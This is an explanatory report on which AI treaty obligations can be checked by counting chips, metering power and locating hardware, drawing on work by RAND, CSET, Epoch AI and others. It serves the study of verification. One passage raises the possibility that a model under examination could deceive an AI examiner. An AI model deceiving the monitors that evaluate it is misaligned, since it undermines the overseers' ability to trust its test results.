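# Which AI treaty obligations can be checked by compute accounting and chip mechanisms alone

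## What does it mean to check an AI treaty without using AI?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they and the companies on their territory build or use artificial intelligence. It might cap the number of specialized chips a country may own, forbid training models above a certain size, or require safety tests before a company releases a new model. No treaty of this kind is in force.

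Verification means checking whether the parties keep to such an agreement. Some checks would consist of counting machines and reading meters, which is similar to what customs officers and nuclear inspectors already do. Others would need machine learning specialists to work out from technical records what a data center had been doing. Others would require judging a trained model, for example whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. It matters how much of a treaty can be checked by counting and metering, because rival states can repeat each other's counts but may never agree on whose experts, or whose AI, to believe.

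### What there is to inspect

AI models run on AI chips, processors built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, together with the code that uses them. Training changes the parameters until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, images or actions, without changing the parameters. The same chip can do either job, so a count of chips doesn't show which one their owner intends to do.

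Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that serves as a common unit of capacity, can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real jobs reach only part of that maximum, a share known as utilization. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 800 years on one H100 and a little over three months on 3,000 of them.

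Because of that arithmetic, a developer of large-scale AI who wants a result within months has to buy thousands of chips, network them into a cluster to work on one job, and find a building with enough power and cooling to run them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, compares chips with the other things a developer needs and concludes that chips are the easiest to account for. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Researchers also do other work, and many people can learn to do what they do. Electricity use leaves a large footprint, and big AI data centers often have their own substations, but the rest of the economy uses electricity too, and an owner could spread chips over many sites to make the demand less conspicuous. Water use is an even less reliable sign, because evaporative cooling uses roughly 1,800 to 2,900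 liters per hour for each megawatt, but a data center can avoid that by using chillers, which use more electricity. High-end AI chips are bulky in large numbers and fairly specialized, so an inspector who tracks them has less reason to look into unrelated activities.

Treaty checks that rely on tracking chips exclude anything a few dozen chips can do, more or less by design. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. With a lower limit, inspectors would have to cover small clusters and even consumer hardware, and they would need more precision than methods based on sampling and approximation are likely to offer. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may not have to run at large scale to be dangerous.

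### Declared and undeclared computing

Verification has two roles, whose names come from computer security. The prover must show that it complies, and is usually a government answering for the companies in its territory. The verifier checks, and can be the other side, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's arsenals, or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The verifier looks for violations, and punishing them is a separate task. It does not need certainty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept, say, 90% confidence, and that it could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

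The process starts with declarations. Owners of large clusters would report what they own and what they used it for. Self-reporting is already common in AI regulation, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organization's scientific advisers, warns that it does not replace outside oversight. Baker and colleagues therefore split the verifier's task into two parts, checking the declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones, and then split each part again:

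- 1.A: The declarations about use are accurate. The prover really did the training or inference that it reported.
- 1.B: The declared uses are allowed. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as a deployment without the required approval or training data that contains prohibited biological sequences.
- 2.A: The declared clusters did no large undeclared work on the side.
- 2.B: There are no large undeclared clusters, whether in a corner of a known data center, at a secret site or scattered over many places.

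If all four statements are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. A rational cheat will go for whichever of the four is easiest to get around, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A verifier with a 95% chance of catching a false declaration and a 30% chance of finding a secret data center has, in practice, a 30% chance of catching a competent violator. Small violations of several kinds could also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues would handle that with a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each part at half the limit for the whole.

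The main tool for 2.A is compute accounting, which compares the declared uses of a cluster with the total computing time it could have supplied. Ten thousand chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner declares 6.5 million, 700,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough for about 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization. The chips may have been idle, so a verifier would also want a power meter on the building.

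Some of the four parts expose much more than others. In this scheme, a declaration of use includes the model's parameters, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues would let verifiers examine these only inside sealed computer systems that release little more than a verdict. A declaration of ownership reveals much less. It could in principle help an enemy pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

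Not every treaty needs all four parts. For a cap on the number of chips a country may own, 2.B is enough, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips are doing. The verifier asks for a declaration of ownership and then looks for chips missing from it. A ban that covers only certain kinds of development needs more, because the verifier must first establish how much of the computing went into development.

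### A test for sorting obligations

The difference between those two rules suggests a general way to sort treaty obligations by the skill it takes to check them. This requires identifying what the verifier measures for each obligation, with what instrument, and how the verifier infers compliance from the reading. Most obligations involve several inferences, and each obligation is classified by its hardest one.

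A measurement-only obligation is one that a verifier can check by counting, locating, metering and doing arithmetic. For example, to check a promise to own no more than 100,000 H100s, the verifier counts the chips using inspectors, serial numbers and sales records, then compares the total with the limit.

A workload-analysis obligation is one that inspectors can check only by working out what the chips were doing. For example, if a state promises to use a certain data center only for inference, inspectors can't tell whether it is keeping that promise by counting the chips. They need readings of power draw or of data traffic between chips, and someone who knows what training looks like in those readings and how an operator might disguise it. This requires expertise in machine learning but not a frontier model.

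Compliance with a model-judgment obligation depends on what a trained model can or will do. One example is a promise not to release any model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The verifier gives the model a set of test questions and measures its answers. Recording the answers is easy, but it is hard to conclude from a poor result that the model cannot give such help, because the model may lack the knowledge or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

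These classes describe the kind of skill a check requires and are a poor guide to how likely it is to succeed. A chip cap is measurement-only, but a verifier could still fail badly if the prover has a secret warehouse of chips. A machine-learning specialist with full access to a cluster, on the other hand, might settle a question about its workload in an afternoon.

Small changes of wording can also move an obligation from one class to another. "No cluster may perform more than 10^25 FLOP of training in a year" is a workload-analysis obligation, because the verifier must separate training from everything else. Without the words "of training", the limit applies to all computing, so the verifier can check it using chip counts and running hours. The second rule is much easier to check but much more burdensome, since it would restrict hospitals and search engines along with AI developers. Many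 treaty proposals involve a similar tradeoff.

The four parts of the Baker scheme fall across all three classes. Searching for undeclared clusters (2.B) requires counting and locating. Checking that a declared training run took place as reported (1.A) requires workload analysis, and one method is to repeat part of the run and compare the results. How to check that a declared use is allowed (1.B) depends on the rule, and often requires judging a model.

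Compute accounting (2.A) is hard to classify because it starts as measurement but can turn into workload analysis, depending on how far the verifier distrusts the prover's declarations. The subtraction is simple, but it relies on the declared hours, so a prover could hide a forbidden job by overstating how long the permitted ones took. To catch that, the verifier has to estimate how long the permitted jobs should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this estimate, along with the expected power draw, among the research problems that still need work.

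*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) arrives at a similar division by examining three goals for a verifier: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. It also explains why so much of the literature focuses on the size of training runs. Ideally, a treaty would permit or forbid a system based on whether experts find it safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature for that, so researchers use the size of the run, which they can hope to measure, as a stand-in.

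The stand-in leaves out a lot. Baker and colleagues give nine sample rules that a treaty might contain, including regular testing of frontier models, a halt to work on any model that poses unmanageable risks, and limits on military models. None of the nine is measurement-only as written. The cap on chip ownership appears in an appendix, among rules they describe as narrower and perhaps more blunt.

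### Whether AI helps and whether it is necessary

People who discuss verification often conflate the claim that AI would help a verifier with the claim that a verifier needs AI.

There is a good case that AI would help. In the sealed systems that Baker and colleagues describe, a fixed program could run the tests, or people or AI agents could examine the material step by step and follow up on anything odd. People pose a greater risk to confidentiality because an inspector who has read a rival's source code will remember some of it. An AI agent could read the same code inside the sealed system and send out only a verdict. It could also review far more material than a team of inspectors.

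None of this establishes that AI is necessary. That would require showing that no meter, fixed program or human specialist could reach the same finding well enough for the treaty's purposes. Checking a chip cap plainly doesn't require AI. It is doubtful that workload analysis does, since the usual tools are human expertise and perhaps a workload classifier, a modest statistical program that labels chip activity by type. The claim that AI is necessary is most plausible for model-judgment obligations, because the verifier has to run the AI model being examined. But the examiner doesn't always have to be an AI too, since a fixed set of questions with a pass mark can serve as a crude test.

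If a check depends on an AI examiner, both sides have to agree on who trained it, how they would know if someone had tampered with it, and whether the model it examines could deceive it. These questions are hard for rivals to settle. Someone can also rig a measuring device such as a power meter, but two governments can take a meter apart together, and they cannot yet do anything comparable with a large AI model.

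### Why the question matters in December 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down at that point, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want a slowdown that someone can verify. In September one signer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that the difficulty of verifying compliance is a problem to take seriously.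 In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's official summary said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither phrase contains anything that a verifier could measure. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Trump also used the talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation. The most specific commitment came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the two leaders wanted a human involved in every major military action, which counting chips could not confirm. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve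 humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

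## Can AI chips be counted and located?

The simplest obligations in an AI treaty would apply to chips regardless of how their owners use them. A state could promise to register its AI chips, to own no more than a fixed number, to keep them at declared sites, and to report every sale or move. All four are measurement-only. To check them, an inspector needs a list of chips, a way to tell them apart, and a way to locate each one. The available methods are fairly good at confirming that a declared chip is where it should be, but much worse at finding undeclared chips.

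### The counting unit

A cap on chips needs a common unit, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The verifier converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The table shows the results for six chips, using speeds that manufacturers published or analysts reported.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | H100-equivalents | Chips that make up 16 H100-equivalents |
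|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 0.15 | about 107 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 | about 51 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 0.8 | about 20 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 1 | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 | about 7 |

A treaty would have to specify how chip speed is measured. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high as these, which a chip reaches only when it can skip half of the multiplications. Newer chips also run much faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support.

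H100-equivalents understate the inference capacity of some chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within American limits on computing speed, and it counts as 0.15 of an H100. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, and inference often depends more on that speed than on the speed of arithmetic. A country under a cap set in H100-equivalents could therefore build up more inference capacity than its total suggests.

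The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a low limit on unmonitored chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would exactly reach the limit, and a single server with eight B200s would exceed it. Chips count together if they share a site or if their owner networks them to work as one, so splitting a cluster between linked buildings would not avoid the limit. To keep 10,000 H100s outside monitored facilities, an owner would have to spread them across 625 separate sites with no such links between them.

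At 40% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would take these chips five years, so an owner just under the 16-chip cutoff is unlikely to complete one. The draft also requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than three weeks. The cutoff is therefore much better at preventing prohibited runs than at preventing unmonitored ones. It is also far below the thousands of chips that RAND's scheme is meant to detect, and it would subject university laboratories and small companies to inspection.

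### Counting by inspection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to locate chips: sending inspectors, or having the chips report their own location. States could start inspections immediately if they were willing to let each other in. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. **Baseline declaration.** Each owner lists its sites and, for each site, the models, quantities and serial numbers of its chips.
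2. **Count.** Inspectors visit and compare the list with what is in the building. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers, so they would probably check a random sample.
3. **Serial numbers.** Inspectors read the number on each sampled chip and look it up. Labels are easy to copy, so a determined state could defeat this step unless the chips have a secure identity.
4. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on the racks and cameras at the exits, mainly to confirm that declared chips do not leave. Chips break down and technicians have to replace them, so the owner logs each opening of a seal.
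5. **Repeat visits.** Inspectors come back, check the seals and recordings, and draw a new sample.

Sampling works well against large removals. Suppose the owner has secretly removed 1% of the 12,500 servers. If inspectors check 300 servers chosen at random from the list, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). If the owner removed only 0.1%, the same sample would catch it about a quarter of the time. But 0.1% of this site is still 100 chips, about six times MIRI's cutoff of 16, so a sample that is adequate for a treaty about clusters of thousands of chips would be too small for one with MIRI's cutoff.

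Sampling from the owner's list also cannot reveal chips that the owner left off it. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks on the floor at random and check whether their chips are on the list. Financial auditors test inventories in both directions for the same reason.

How much notice owners get before an audit also matters. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about a proposed American law, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. An owner could also inflate its chip count by showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. Seals and same-day visits to both sites would each make that harder.

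Reports of transfers are easiest to check if the seller and the buyer both file them. If a serial number leaves one owner's list and never appears on another's, inspectors know which shipment to ask about. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some export shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

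### The chip balance sheet

Inspectors can count only in places they know about. A balance sheet gives them a separate estimate of how many chips a country should have:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, makes 200,000, imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 50,000. It should end with 1,400,000. If it declares 1,340,000, then 60,000, or about 4%, are unaccounted for. Even that gap could matter a great deal, because 60,000 H100-equivalents in a single cluster at 40% utilization could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five days.

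The balance is practical because few companies make the important parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and three companies make nearly all of the high-speed memory that goes with them. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips ahead of searching for secret data centers partly because this supply chain is narrow. With so few suppliers, a verifier can also check one company's figures against another's. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so a million of them need five million stacks. If the memory makers delivered half a million extra stacks, the verifier could ask where another 100,000 chips went.

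Factory waste is harder to check. Some chips on every wafer fail, and the factory discards them. If a manufacturer reports that 70% passed when the true figure was 75%, it can hide about 71,000 good chips for every million it declares. Inspectors would have to watch the testing and the destruction of rejects as well as the shipments leaving the factory.

Trade records already contain the kind of unexplained gap that treaty inspectors would face. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the MIRI draft, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 100,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the other server parts. The gap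 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish how many chips crossed the border, since customs offices can also classify, value or date the same goods differently. It also doesn't show where the chips are now or how they are being used. Matching records would be only modestly reassuring, because a state that controls several of the entries can falsify them so that they agree.

Other evidence suggests that smuggling is common. More than 450,000 advanced AI chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but Feldgoise stresses that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the trade remains hidden, which would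 make the true total two or ten times the detected amount. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

An accurate count of chips can still assign them to the wrong owner. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, so a register based on TSMC's sales would have listed those chips under other names. A treaty register would need checks on who really controls each buyer, which is ordinary work for financial investigators and requires no machine learning.

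The stock of chips that exists when the treaty begins is a bigger weakness. If a country has 5 million H100-equivalents and the verifier knows that figure to within 5%, the count could be off by 250,000, however carefully everyone records new production. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips would remain just as dangerous after new ones outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also would not rely on owners to come forward, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Their draft combines sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Their description of the problem seems right to me, but it means that the baseline depends on far more than bookkeeping.

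Chinese production weakens the balance further. The United States now allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that this has changed China's drive to build its own AI hardware. Chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese buyer never appear in Taiwanese or American sales records. Foreign inspectors would need access to the factories to count them, or reliable figures for the memory and equipment the factories use. China would have a similar problem with American companies, whose books it cannot audit.

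### Location by signal timing

Instead of visiting a chip, a verifier can measure how quickly it answers a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

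Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In optical fiber, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer, because a cheater might use a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

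A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia, Cambodia or western Indonesia. Replies to several servers narrow the location to the area within range of all of them. To distinguish two buildings 1 km apart, the verifier would have to detect a timing difference of about 10 microseconds, which ordinary delays in network equipment can easily exceed. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

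Slow networks make the limits looser. *AI Compute Governance: Verifying AI Chip Location*, an online post, gives an example in which a chip must answer a server within 6 milliseconds. It assumes a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer, six times that of light in straight fiber. With that delay, a chip must be within 100 km of the server to answer in time, but an operator who cheats by using a perfect fiber connection could place the chip up to 600 km away. The verifier therefore needs trusted servers close to every group of chips, which the post describes as possibly prohibitive.

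The method's advantage is that an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A delay only enlarges the area in which the chip might be, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats an unusually large area as a warning sign in itself. GPS is much more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers it easier to fake.

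Timing locates whatever holds the secret key, so a thief who extracts the key can answer from anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing chips by their physical quirks instead. Chips that are switched off do not answer. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timing offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when a smuggler is likely to divert them.

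A treaty would also require more precise chip locations than export controls do. To enforce export controls, American officials want to know whether a chip is in China, and locating it to within a circle 1,500 km across may be enough to rule that out. Under a treaty, millions of chips would be in China legitimately, and the verifier would want to know whether each one was at its declared site. If a chip replies to a server in Beijing within 1 millisecond, it is within 150 km of that server, an area with room for many data centers.

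### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. It compares five kinds of method that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, could use to check where exported chips are: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, signal timing and topology-based methods, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

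CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. Avellar is more willing to use video, as a cheaper option for following up on an anomaly, but warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate a false feed with AI.

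CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform signal timing in any of them. Timing also scales better, since a server can query another thousand chips far more cheaply than an inspector can visit them. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it finds that "significant shortcomings" limit their value and that others have paid these too little attention. Feldgoise said that no one can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

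The report recommends a centralized timing system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. BIS would at first let companies choose their own methods, and after a testing period could require the ones that worked best. A single body would keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because otherwise it could become unclear who is responsible for a missing chip. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

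Much of this would apply to a treaty, but the cost comparison might not. The simulations concern smugglers, whereas a treaty has to deal with a government that owns the buildings, controls the networks and can spend heavily on extracting keys from chips. China would also be unlikely to accept servers run by an operator certified by an American agency. The two sides would need servers that both could inspect, and probably more physical visits than CSET recommends for exports.

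### American law and Nvidia's software in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no American law required AI chips to report their location. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. According to Rehman, it would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be signal timing or periodic on-site audits. The text also states that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, a point the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes in the bill's defense.

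Supporters hope to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Reuters reported in November that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, including this one (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Rehman expected the final text in December. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that this route prevents a proper debate.

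Manufacturers have disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

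On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would, on its own initiative, require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It relies on server telemetry and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date and will continue to check customers' sites in person.

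Customers have a reason to cooperate. In November BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at one Nvidia reseller said the company would adopt the software if it helped customers get licenses.

For a treaty, these measures cover only some of one side's chips. The Chip Security Act would apply to exports, so it would give China no information about chips inside the United States. Smugglers may have taken more than four times as many chips into China in two years as Fleet Intelligence covers, and Fleet Intelligence does not locate Huawei's chips.

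## Can undeclared data centers be found from their power use?

A chip that never reports its location still uses electricity and gives off heat. Two kinds of treaty obligation rely on this. A state could promise to declare every data center above a certain power, or to keep each data center under a power cap. Both are measurement-only, but the first is much harder to check because someone has to search the country for undeclared sites, while an inspector can check a cap at a declared site with a few good meters.

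*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalog of ten methods. A state could use five of them without the other side's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The catalog also lists a way to evade each method, such as putting the data center underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or building it inside a power plant. It gives no odds of success. Researchers have since published numerical estimates for several of these methods, mostly in 2026.

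### Metering a declared site

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that good electricity meters are accurate to within 0.1% to 0.5%. At a 100 MW site, an error of 0.5% would hide only enough power for a few hundred H100s, so the meters are accurate enough.

Inspectors have to find every source of power. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where permits covered 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A meter on the grid connection would have missed any power those turbines supplied. Inspectors would therefore also meter the generators and check that the total supply equals the sum of what the site's buildings use. A gap would suggest an undeclared load.

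### How much power a hidden site would need

An H100 working at 40% utilization for a year performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP, so reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 of them. According to Parshall, a server actually draws about 1 kW per H100, before cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group sizes data centers, assumes that a site's total power is 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, unless one of the largest cloud companies runs it. At that ratio, the site draws 1.4 kW per chip.

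The table also shows what cooling equipment would be visible at each size, based mainly on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The household figures use Parshall's average of 1.2 kW per American household.

| Computing done in one year | H100-equivalents | Power | Households using as much | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.1 MW | about 90 | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
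| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW | about 930 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 11 MW | about 9,300 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 110 MW | about 93,000 | Large banks of cooling equipment, and a substation |

A violator could halve the number of chips by training for two years instead of one. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic would halve it again, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs already use 8-bit arithmetic. With both changes, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 20,000 H100s, which is Parshall's figure, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2,000, which would draw roughly 3 MW.

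A training run much longer than two years would probably not be worth starting, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Parshall estimates the longest worthwhile run, in years, as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. Under a strict treaty, those rates might add up to 0.49, which gives about two years. At today's rates, the limit is four and a half months.

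### What satellite images show

Analysts can't see chips in satellite images, so they look for the equipment around them. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW. Much of the reason is cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a bank of cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. A 1 MW data center doesn't stand out in this way, and a 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-meter container. The 10 MW figure also draws on a test of one image classifier,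 which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. This evidence is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample.

FAS considers optical satellite images well suited to following the construction of known data centers but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometer, so one pass over all of China would cost over $140 million. Governments have their own satellites and could skip the deserts, but they would still need some way to narrow the search.

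Epoch AI's search gives an idea of what outsiders can find. Its database covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so these figures are not detection rates. But it says that it may be missing many sites under 100 MW, even though most data center companies are not hiding anything. Less is known about China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count exceeds 24,000 MW, and a hidden 11 MW site would add less than 0.05% to that.

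Some large sites have none of the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Thermal images can help with buildings that look ambiguous. The satellite company SatVu, in SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, advertises heat images that show when a data center starts operating. Wasil and colleagues thought infrared particularly promising for concealed sites, because the heat is hard to mask. It is easier to mask in the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated how much a 200 MW cluster on the seabed would warm the water flowing over it:

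temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 meters wide would warm the water by about 0.3 °C if its heat mixed over 10 meters of depth in a current of 0.17 meters per second. This rise is within the natural variation of sea surface temperature, and it would be smaller in most coastal currents because they are faster. A site on land could similarly release its heat into a river or mix it with heat from a steel mill.

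### From megawatts to computing capacity

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment, but estimating computing capacity from power takes several more assumptions. For example, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used satellite images and public records to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

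The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably hold no powerful AI chips. In the other two, analysts found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. Three seemed to be operating, based on evidence that included what looked like vapor above a cooling tower and colored ghosting in the images where fan blades had moved during the exposure.

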